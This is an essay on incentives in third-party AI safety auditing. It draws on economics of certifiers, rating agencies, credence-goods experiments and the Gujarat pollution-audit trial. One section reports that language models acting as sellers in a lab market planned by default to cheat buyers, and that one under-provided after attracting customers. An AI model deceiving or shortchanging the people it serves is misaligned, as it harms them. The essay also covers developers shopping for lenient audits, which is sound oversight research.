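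Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that chooses its fee and publicly commits to a rule about what it will reveal. Suppose the value of AI systems to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each developer knows the value of its own system, but buyers know only the range. The certifier could publish the exact value of every system whose developer pays. Its most profitable fee would then be 2.5. Developers with systems worth more than 5 would pay it, and buyers would value each of the rest at 2.5, which is their true average. A developer whose system is worth exactly 5 would be left with 2.5 whether it paid or not. Half of all developers would pay, so the certifier would collect an average of 1.25 per developer.

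The other option is to give the same certificate to everyone who pays. If all developers buy one, a certified system is worth 5 on average, and buyers will pay 5 for it. If buyers also assume that a system without a certificate is worthless, every developer will pay up to 5 to have one. The certifier collects four times as much, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. Because every developer has one, buyers never find out that they were wrong to assume uncertified systems are worthless.

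The certifier in this model honestly applies the rule it announced. It would also reject systems with negative value to buyers, because certifying them would lower the value of the certificate. In general, it reveals only as much as trade requires. The certificate would therefore help the hospital's committee rule out systems that are plainly not worth having, but not choose among the rest. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though this is less encouraging in light of models where the client can pick among the results.

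### Rating agencies and trusting buyers

Most of those models are about credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The seller of the bond (the issuer) usually pays the agency. Agencies gave high grades to mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008, which led economists to ask why the agencies' concern for their reputations had not prevented this.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, model an agency that earns income from rating complex products and from other business that also depends on its reputation. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if the other business provides a large enough share of its income. If complex products bring in most of the income and the agency already has a very good reputation, it gives some bad products good ratings. The model produces cycles in which the agency earns trust by being strict,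 becomes lax, loses that trust when a failure exposes its lax ratings, and then has to earn it again.

A large firm with many lines of business is a safer AI auditor than a specialist only if it would lose its other income when the public lost faith in it as an auditor. Consulting fees from the developer it audits don't meet this condition, because they depend on keeping that developer happy.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which issuers see a rating before deciding whether to buy it, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition between agencies can make this market less efficient, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Agencies also inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures that could damage an agency's reputation are less likely. A hospital committee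 that reads "300 attacks, none successful" in a red-team report and looks no further is trusting in the same way as these investors.

Published ratings can be biased even when every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that each agency gives its honest and unbiased opinion. With simple assets the agencies mostly agree, so an issuer gains little by asking several. With complex assets their opinions differ, and an issuer who publishes only the best one creates an upward bias. More agencies make the bias worse. AI systems are complex in this sense, since competent testers with different methods can easily reach different results on the same model.

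### The arithmetic of auditor shopping

Suppose an honest auditor wrongly passes an unsafe system 20% of the time. A developer with an unsafe system hires three such auditors, whose errors are independent, and shows the hospital only the best report. All three auditors catch the fault 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the developer gets at least one pass 49% of the time. That chance rises to 67% with five auditors and 89% with ten.

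Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, safe ones always pass an audit, and each auditor independently passes an unsafe one a fifth of the time. If the developer would have tried only one auditor, a system that passed has a one-in-six chance of being unsafe. If the developer would have tried up to three, the chance is about one in three. The hospital's committee could allow for this if it knew how many auditors the developer tried, but it sees the same document in every case.

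The benefit of shopping depends on how independent the auditors are. If all three use the same tests and miss the same faults, the second and third audits leave the developer's chance of a pass at 20%. Real auditors presumably fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Using different methods makes a set of audits more informative when readers see all of them, but it also makes shopping more profitable when they don't.

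The same three audits would be strong evidence if the developer had to publish them all. The chance that all three wrongly pass an unsafe system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro therefore recommend that agencies disclose every rating they produce and that issuers pay before they see the result. With upfront payment, the agency's fee no longer depends on the result, though the client can still reward a lenient agency with its next contract.

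A developer can also shop within a single evaluator by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. Simulations in the same research found that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. If random error in a score has standard deviation σ, the best of N equally good attempts will on average beat their true level by up to σ√(2 ln N). This grows slowly with N, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra attempts.

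### When silence is informative

In theory, developers may publish their audits even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers' suspicion of sellers who withhold information can be enough to make sellers disclose it.

Suppose again that systems range evenly in value from 0 to 10, and that every developer has a truthful audit report showing the value of its system. If nobody publishes, buyers value every system at 5. Developers with systems worth more than 5 gain by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the remaining systems are worth between 0 and 5, and value them at 2.5. Developers with systems worth between 2.5 and 5 now publish too, and buyers lower their valuation of the rest to 1.25. This process, known as unravelling, continues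 until only the developer with the worst system has nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers can safely assume that an unpublished report shows a value of 0.

The argument should also apply to the depth of an audit. An auditor whose specialists wrote 300 different attacks has good reason to say so and show the log. Readers should therefore be suspicious of an auditor who reports only the number of attacks.

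Unravelling can stop early if any of several conditions fails. Publishing has to cost the developer little. If it costs 2, for instance because the report gives away trade secrets or helps attackers, developers with systems worth less than 4 stay silent. Buyers have to agree on what counts as good news, which is one attraction of the standardised AI disclosures that Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose. Buyers must also be able to trust what a developer publishes. A developer can easily publish a true but shallow report, and buyers who don't recognise it as shallow will reward the developer for it.

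Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the developer has a report. Suppose only half of developers have an audit report and outsiders cannot tell which ones. A developer with a bad report can then pass for one that was never audited. In the same example, buyers value a system with no published report at about 4.1, so developers whose reports show less than that withhold them. These are 41% of the developers with reports. If 90% of developers have reports, the cutoff falls to 2.4. Requiring developers to disclose that an audit took place, but not what it found, would in theory restart the unravelling among audited developers. The rule would have to cover every audit, because a developer with three reports could otherwise publish the best one and appear fully open.

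Finally, buyers have to notice when a report is missing and draw the right conclusion. If they ignore its absence, a developer with a system of below-average value has no reason to publish. Large insurers might well ask what is missing, but patients almost certainly won't.

### Paying auditors without knowing which are good

Governments could also pay for better auditing directly. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants to do this but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In the main example, a good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time and a bad one never does. Good auditing is expensive, so without a subsidy a good auditor loses 1 while a bad one breaks even. The AI companies are in a race in which skipping safety work makes them faster but risks disaster. If an auditor catches a company skipping it, the company has to slow down. The model assumes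 that companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave.

A flat subsidy doesn't improve auditing, because it raises the income of good and bad auditors by the same amount and bad auditing still pays 1 more. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, whatever its size. Companies do their safety work when they face a good auditor, who then catches nobody, collects no bounty and still earns 1 less than a bad auditor. Auditors therefore stop investing in quality, and companies go back to skipping safety work.

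Bova and co-authors recommend paying every auditor a subsidy and taking it back from any who let an unsafe company through. Good auditors keep the subsidy because the companies they audit behave safely, while bad auditors lose it. In this model, any subsidy above 1 makes good auditing the better choice. The researchers then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With a subsidy of 1.2, many but not all auditors became good ones. If companies were safe for a while by chance, auditors grew complacent and unsafe behaviour could return. Where the risk from AI was low, the scheme also slowed down some companies when faster development would have been better for society.

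The scheme depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed, and in the model it always does. If it discovered only a share x of the misses, a bad auditor would keep the subsidy the rest of the time, and the subsidy would have to exceed 1/x. At x = 2%, it would have to exceed 50 instead of 1. The clawback therefore has the same weakness as reputation and liability, although a government could raise x by investigating incidents and testing models itself. Bova and co-authors say that the government needs strong monitoring capacity.

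The case against bounties is also weaker if developers cannot judge their auditors. A developer that mistook a good auditor for a bad one would skip safety work and get caught, and the bounty would then pay out. The assumption that developers can judge auditors is roughly reasonable, since they see much more of an auditor than a government does, but a clean report gives even the developer little evidence of the auditor's quality.

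One warning in *Both eyes open* also applies to reputation. If the public gives its trust to the auditors who expose the most failures, that trust acts as a bounty. Auditors whose clients behave well would get no credit, and some might exaggerate what they find. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in a game for training one AI model to solve problems and another to check its answers. In the basic version of the game, a harsher penalty for bad answers makes the checker look less often in equilibrium and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. An auditor's effort likewise depends partly on how much misbehaviour it expects to find, though the game is not a model of an audit market.

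### A simulated market with a captured evaluator

Models like these leave out most of the market so that they stay simple enough to solve. Dave and colleagues include more of it in a simulation, but their model has no solution that can be checked by hand. It has six AI developers, one evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 monthly rounds. The simulation can run with all of them following fixed rules, or with language models making the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator.

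The main experiment examines whether the evaluator should keep its test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them. In the language-model runs, secrecy brought scores closer to what customers experienced on 10 of 13 tests and moved them further away on the other three. In one of those three, a test of clinical reasoning, the hidden version gave more weight to general reasoning, where the developers were strong, and less to medical knowledge, so scores rose although the systems were no better for medical users. The researchers wrote this difference between the public and hidden tests into the simulation and did not check whether real tests have it.

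A smaller experiment examines evaluator capture, in which the evaluator depends on money from the developers it scores. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score, and could buy early information about new tests. The researchers measured market concentration as the sum of squared market shares, which equals 1 when a single firm has the whole market. Compared with an evaluator that sold nothing, concentration was 0.041 higher over 30 rule-based runs and 0.029 lower over two runs with language models.

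Neither number is reliable. A difference as large as the first would appear by chance about one time in five, and two runs are too few to establish anything. Dave and colleagues say the disagreement may result from how the simulated firms make decisions, and they do not present it as a finding about markets. In both language-model runs, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction also widened slightly, by about 0.01, as one would expect when developers can keep the best of several noisy scores.

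A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an effect, and sometimes that the effect disappears when one assumption changes. It also lets researchers observe what nobody can see in a real market, such as every product's true quality. It can't show that the effect exists outside the simulation or how large it would be, and Dave and colleagues describe theirs as a source of hypotheses. Agreement between the two modes would be only limited support, because both use the same scoring rules. Their simulation also has only one evaluator, which loses no trust when its track record is poor, so it can't test whether developers would shop among auditors or whether reputation would stop them.

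## Experiments with buyers and expert sellers

The simulated market of Dave and colleagues had no human participants, so it cannot show how people behave when money is at stake. Economists have studied that with two kinds of experiment. In laboratory experiments, volunteers trade with each other for cash under rules set by the researchers. In field experiments, undercover customers take a known problem to real shops, garages or dentists, and the researchers compare the service they get with the service they needed.

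### A laboratory market with sixteen sets of rules

Many later experiments build on one that Dulleck and colleagues ran with 936 students and published in 2011. It used the same values as the worked examples above, so the two services cost the seller 2 and 6. Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In every round, the sellers posted prices and the buyers decided whether to trade. A seller with a customer then learned what the customer needed and chose which service to provide and which price to charge. After the round, buyers saw their earnings, from which they could tell whether the seller had solved the problem. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and participants earned 14 euros on average.

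The researchers switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off, giving 16 combinations. The software enforced liability and verifiability as defined in the model. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but did not learn how those sellers had treated other buyers. With competition, buyers could choose among all four sellers instead of facing one at random.

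The table leaves out the four combinations with both rules, which had results similar to those with liability alone. The under-provision rate covers only buyers who needed the expensive service, and the overcharging rate covers only buyers with a minor problem who received the cheap service. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Market | Rule | Trade | Under-provision | Overcharging | Efficiency |
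|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| One seller | Verifiability | 50% | 60% | – | 16% |
| One seller | Liability | 82% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Reputation | None | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Reputation | Verifiability | 60% | 38% | – | 30% |
| Reputation | Liability | 76% | – | 70% | 72% |
| Competition | None | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Competition | Verifiability | 88% | 53% | – | 34% |
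| Competition | Liability | 99% | – | 70% | 92% |
| Competition and reputation | None | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Competition and reputation | Verifiability | 93% | 36% | – | 46% |
| Competition and reputation | Liability | 98% | – | 66% | 96% |

With one seller, the theory predicts no trade without a rule and full efficiency with either liability or verifiability. In the experiment, liability raised efficiency from 18% to 84%, close to the prediction, but efficiency with verifiability was only 16%.

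Part of the liability result comes from the design itself. The experiment made it impossible for liable sellers to under-provide, so nobody had to discover bad work, prove it or sue over it. The 84% is therefore evidence of how well a market works once under-provision is impossible, not evidence that the threat of a lawsuit would prevent it. The experiment did establish that the other ways to cheat do little damage on their own. Sellers overcharged three times out of four, but their two prices were usually close together, so buyers lost little and kept trading. Buyers paid more for the protection, 7.8 on average compared with 7.1 without a rule.

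Verifiability was just as perfect but still failed. Sellers posted prices with the equal margins that the theory calls for, such as 6 and 10, in only about 4% of cases. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 on average. But at those prices the seller earns 4 on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one, and so makes more by under-providing.

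Equal margins did not make sellers honest either. Sellers who posted them in the one-seller market with verifiability over-provided 40% of the time, although the model assumes that sellers are honest when they have nothing to gain by cheating. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 whichever service the buyer gets. A buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 after the cheap service and only 2 after the expensive one, so a seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can close the gap by doing unnecessary work, without earning any less. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a survey of research since 2006, describes a follow-up experiment in which fewer than a quarter of sellers had the purely self-interested preferences that the standard model assumes.

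This result counts against the idea that an auditor who charges one day rate for all work will choose the right audit. A single rate removes a financial reason to cheat but gives the auditor no reason to be careful. After this experiment, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter concluded that proof such as the mechanic's replaced part hardly helped.

That conclusion is a little too strong for markets where buyers could both choose among sellers and recognise them. In those markets, efficiency was 46% with verifiability and 14% without it, and under-provision was 36% with it and 64% without it. Verifiability seems to help buyers who can switch sellers, though these markets still did far worse than the ones with liability.

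### What the buyers learned, and how slowly

With one seller per buyer and no rule, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, with no visible reward for doing so. About as many did the cheap job every time and charged the high price. Buyers could not tell the two kinds apart in advance. They earned 1.0 per round on average, when they could have earned 1.6 by staying out of the market.

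Buyers reacted strongly to bad service when they noticed it. In the markets without liability, they traded 57% of the time in the round after a seller had solved their problem and 32% of the time after a seller had failed to. But a buyer with a minor problem was satisfied by the cheap service and did not learn whether the seller would have provided the expensive one if it had been needed. A developer with a clean report is in the same position, except that a buyer in the laboratory might have a serious problem in the next round and would then notice if the seller failed to fix it.

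Buyers trusted sellers more when they could recognise them, but sellers did not become more thorough. With no rule in place, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell, but under-provision stayed at a little over half. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation can leave customers worse off by making them too trusting. They contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which every buyer needed the good service and so always noticed a bad one. Reputation had a large effect in those experiments, whether buyers knew only their own history with a seller or everyone's. This fits the formula in the previous section, where reputation weakens as the chance of exposure falls. In the 2011 experiment, a seller who always did the cheap job visibly failed about half of all customers, compared with the illustrative 2% for a shallow AI audit, and reputation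 was already too weak to stop under-provision.

Competition cut prices by about two points and drew in more buyers, but it did not reduce cheating. Without a rule, under-provision was 73% with competition and 53% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When competition was combined with liability, sellers undercut each other so much that they earned less than they would have by staying out of the market. The software prevented them from recovering the loss by doing worse work, but a real audit firm that bid too low would have that option.

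According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Mimra and co-authors later compared price competition with fixed prices in a similar laboratory market and found more under-provision and overcharging when sellers competed on price. Low prices make a good reputation less valuable, as Klein and Leffler argued.

### Undercover customers

Students in a laboratory experiment might cheat because they treat it as a game. Field experiments avoid this problem because the sellers are professionals who do not know they are in a study.

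Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested computer repair shops in Austria. Undercover customers with identical scripts took computers to 61 shops, each with the same bad memory module installed by the researchers (Boing Boing, *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance*, 2016). Half of the customers said that insurance would cover the repair. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Harder jobs cannot explain the difference, since every machine had the same fault. The extra money went mainly on unnecessary parts and on hours that nobody had worked. When surveyed about such bills, repair shops usually said that insured customers care less about the cost because someone else is paying.

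Taxi drivers in Athens behaved similarly. They overcharged 37% of passengers who mentioned that an employer would reimburse the fare and 20% of those who did not. In both markets, sellers inferred from one sentence what the customer would not bother to check. A developer that pays for its own audit cares about the bill but may not care much about a missed fault that harms someone else. The same reasoning suggests that an auditor would do a less thorough audit rather than inflate its hours, though neither experiment tested this.

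In a later experiment, published in 2023, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested whether informed customers get a better deal at German computer shops. Some customers said nothing about the cause of the fault, some offered a correct diagnosis of the kind that people find online, and some offered a wrong one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that the correct diagnosis made no difference to prices, while the wrong one doubled them.

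The hospital's purchasing committee could make the same mistake. If it has read about one famous attack and asks for a report on that attack, an auditor can sell it one, even though the attack is not the hospital's main risk.

The other obvious defence is a second opinion. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020), a test patient in his twenties with a superficial cavity visited 180 Swiss dentists. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a tooth and checking it again after a year, without filling it, according to The Journalist's Resource. Fifty dentists (28%) recommended treatment anyway. The researchers counted all 50 recommendations as over-provision, though a few dentists may have honestly disagreed with the guidelines.

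In some visits the patient said that he had posted his X-ray on a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. The rate of unnecessary recommendations was 27% with the remark and 29% without it. If about half of the visits included the remark, chance alone could move that difference by 13 points in either direction, so the result is also consistent with a moderate benefit. The dentists also did not know whether the patient would act on the other opinion.

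In the dental data, dentists with more competitors nearby were no more restrained. Dentists who could offer an early appointment recommended unnecessary treatment more often, which supports Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue. The researchers could not randomly assign either competition or appointment availability.

### Which findings recur

Liability has the most consistent record. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that it works under a wider range of assumptions than verifiability, because it is effective whether sellers are selfish, generous or spiteful. But they doubt it works as well outside the laboratory, where customers often cannot prove a failure.

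They find no systematic effect of reputation. In one of the field experiments they review, Schneider had an undercover customer tell some garages that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and tell others that he was about to move away. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee by about 37% but did not improve the repairs. The garages competed on what customers could easily see. Auditors who want repeat business could likewise offer a lower fee or a more polished report. Public ratings may work better than a customer's own memory of past service. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites the 2023 repair experiment as evidence that online ratings improve outcomes. But those ratings come from customers who know whether their computer works.

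The evidence on competition is mixed. German garages with more rivals within 10 kilometres defrauded undercover customers less often, but competition made no difference among the Swiss dentists. Second opinions have worked better in the laboratory than they did with the dentists. In one experiment they reduced over-provision, though the market as a whole gained only if a second opinion was cheap. In another, by Agarwal, Liu and Prasad, sellers had to spend effort to diagnose the problem, as auditors do, and the option of a second opinion made correct treatment more likely. Buyers in that setting look for two experts who agree, and experts who are guessing rarely do. This check would not expose a lazy red team, because two red teams can easily agree by both reporting "no failure found".

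Researchers have also tried to remove the conflict of interest by having one expert diagnose and another do the work. In a laboratory experiment by Greiner and co-authors, this reduced over-provision by 26% but increased under-provision by 19%, and efficiency hardly changed. A comparable rule for audits would bar auditors from selling the repairs they recommend. On this evidence, the rule would reduce unnecessary work, but unnecessary work is probably not the main danger when the client wants an easy pass.

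### Language models in the same market

Erlei, and later Erlei and Meub, put language models into the market that Dulleck and colleagues had designed. Each model received the rules, answered comprehension questions, and then set prices or chose a seller. The researchers also varied the seller's instructions, which either gave no objective or told the model to maximise its own payoff, maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller, or pursue only fairness between the two.

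The 2025 study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, in markets that lasted one round. Without liability, none of the model buyers approached a seller, because the prices were too high for a buyer who expected to be cheated. The buyers were right to expect this. Sellers had to decide in advance how they would treat each possible customer, and by default they planned to cheat. Giving the sellers a social objective reduced the planned cheating.

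Erlei also let people trade with the models. When no liability rule protected them, human buyers were warier of model sellers than of human sellers. The model sellers still earned more than human sellers, at the buyers' expense, so a business would have a reason to use them even though the market as a whole did worse. The most troubling case was under verifiability, with a model that had seen data from earlier human markets. It set the theoretically recommended prices, attracted more customers, and then under-provided on a large scale.

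The best results came when human sellers could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Most sellers delegated, and the two most popular objectives were the joint payoff and the seller's own payoff. When buyers could see each seller's chosen objective, they went to sellers who chose the joint payoff, and the market became very efficient even with no other rule. The gain disappeared when the objective was hidden.

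Disclosure worked here as Grossman and Milgrom said it should, but the experimenter made this much easier by guaranteeing that the model followed the disclosed objective. Nobody provides that guarantee when an audit firm publishes a statement of its values.

Erlei and Meub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added 16-round markets. In single-round markets without liability, trade again mostly collapsed unless sellers had the joint-payoff objective, in which case they attracted buyers with ruinously low prices. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most buyers into every version of the market, but sellers without a social objective kept cheating. Markets with verifiability did no better than markets with no rule. Reputation had small, inconsistent effects, often slightly reducing under-provision and overcharging but increasing over-provision. The model buyers chose by price and ignored the margins,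 which would have revealed a seller's incentive to cheat.

Models predictably cheat less when instructed to care about the buyer. The more useful finding is that models with no stated objective cheated in both studies. That result may depend on the wording of the instructions, which Erlei found could change the prices that models set. Newer models could also behave differently.

### Where an audit differs from a repair

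The laboratory experiments are useful because they change one rule at a time. In a real market, the firms that prove their work may also be the careful ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of proof from the effect of care. When verifiability fails in the laboratory, the cause is verifiability itself or how people use it.

Unlike buyers of audits, however, the participants learned every round whether the service had worked, and they dealt with sellers who received a perfect diagnosis for free. When Balafoutas and co-authors made the diagnosis uncertain in a later experiment, efficiency fell by about 16% as sellers provided the wrong service more often and buyers stayed away. An AI auditor is much less certain of what it is looking for than the sellers in that experiment were.

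Because the stakes are small, the experiments could overstate or understate how much audit firms would cheat. A student who cheats gains about a euro, while an audit firm could gain far more from cheating and lose far more in a scandal. Professionals may not be more honest, since car mechanics in one laboratory experiment did more unnecessary work than the other participants.

These differences weaken some findings more than others. Verifiability and private reputation did poorly even with perfect proof and quick feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to do better where proof is partial and failures stay hidden, though professional buyers who understand margins might do better than students. Liability did well, but only in a setting where it always worked, which is the condition audits are least likely to meet.

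These experiments differ most from AI safety audits in what the buyers wanted. Every student wanted the problem solved, and every undercover customer wanted a working computer or sound advice about a tooth. None of them would have paid extra for a seller who overlooked the fault. Evidence about clients who would rather not know has to come from markets where auditors judge the firms that hire them, such as the market for pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where economists ran a field trial.

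## Evidence from audit and rating markets outside AI

In Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily need a yearly environmental audit. The state's High Court created this system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to both the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

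The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence, and the regulator could close a polluting factory or cut off its electricity.

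Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all admitted that nobody trusted the reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. These are the shallow audits described by the credence-goods model, and the clients did not object to them.

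### What the trial changed

The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial covering 2009 and 2010, which included all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to new rules, while the rest, the control group, continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom the factory could not replace. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the audit and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of factory, so they were not competing for the work. Auditors knew the odds of a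 back-check but not which visits would be checked.

The researchers set no penalty for inaccurate readings in the first year. In the second, they tied pay to accuracy, measured as the average gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

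### How the false reports came to light

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges on unannounced visits to a sample of control factories. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the pollution actually leaving the pipes and chimneys.

The clearest case was particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks put only 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit, so factories cleaning up just enough to comply can't explain the auditors' pattern. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Apparently, auditors invented narrow passes even for factories that would have passed easily, because this was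 cheaper than taking measurements.

| | Auditee-pays system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely shown as legal, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false passes. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a factory under the new rules than at one that had hired it directly. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement. Comparing each firm's readings directly with back-checks gives a less certain result, because there are fewer of those readings and chance could explain the difference.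 Still, the trial is strong evidence that auditors who file false reports under one payment system can file much more accurate ones under another.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty control factories also make the overall effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

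The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Government records suggest that factories slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up because they had little to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

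Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### A package with inseparable parts

The trial cannot separate the effects of the changes, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor that faces back-checks but still needs factories to hire it benefits from a reputation for leniency. If its fee rises but no one checks its work, it can keep the extra money or pass some back to the client. Randomly assigning auditors helps little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

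The study offers some clues about the separate effects of the reform's parts. At the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that January could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at control factories after a recent back-check there. Neither finding establishes what would happen if AI developers agreed to back-checks but kept choosing and paying their auditors, which is probably the version of the reform they would find easiest to accept.

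The Gujarat trial also had advantages that AI audits mostly lack. Two teams measuring the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two careless red teams can agree because both found nothing. The trial also covered hundreds of similar factories. If each visit has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, a team that makes 45 visits a year to 15 factories has almost no chance of avoiding one. At the same rate, an AI auditor with three contracts a year would have about a 50% chance of avoiding back-checks all year. Finally, the regulator could shut a factory down, while a developer's customers can usually only decline to buy.

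In 2015 the regulator extended the reform across the state. According to J-PAL, factories pay a fixed price, and software assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to SCC Online, a legal news service. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on transparency and who has authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility. These reforms show that governments can adopt random assignment on a large scale, but not that the reports stay honest. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

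### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a "trust" seal, a badge from an outside body that had supposedly approved how they treated visitors. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail it received. It also installed each site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer and checked for spyware.

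Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a rational visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same pattern.

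Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which dealt with privacy and did not forbid sites from sending hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, the seal could still attract untrustworthy sites if they had the most to gain from looking safe. TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

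The problem seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 failed the tests, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged past members by their later conduct. He suggests that the reputable companies that founded TRUSTe gave the seal its good name, and worse sites then took advantage of it. Such a seal can stay profitable for years if visitors are slow to learn that it has become less reliable.

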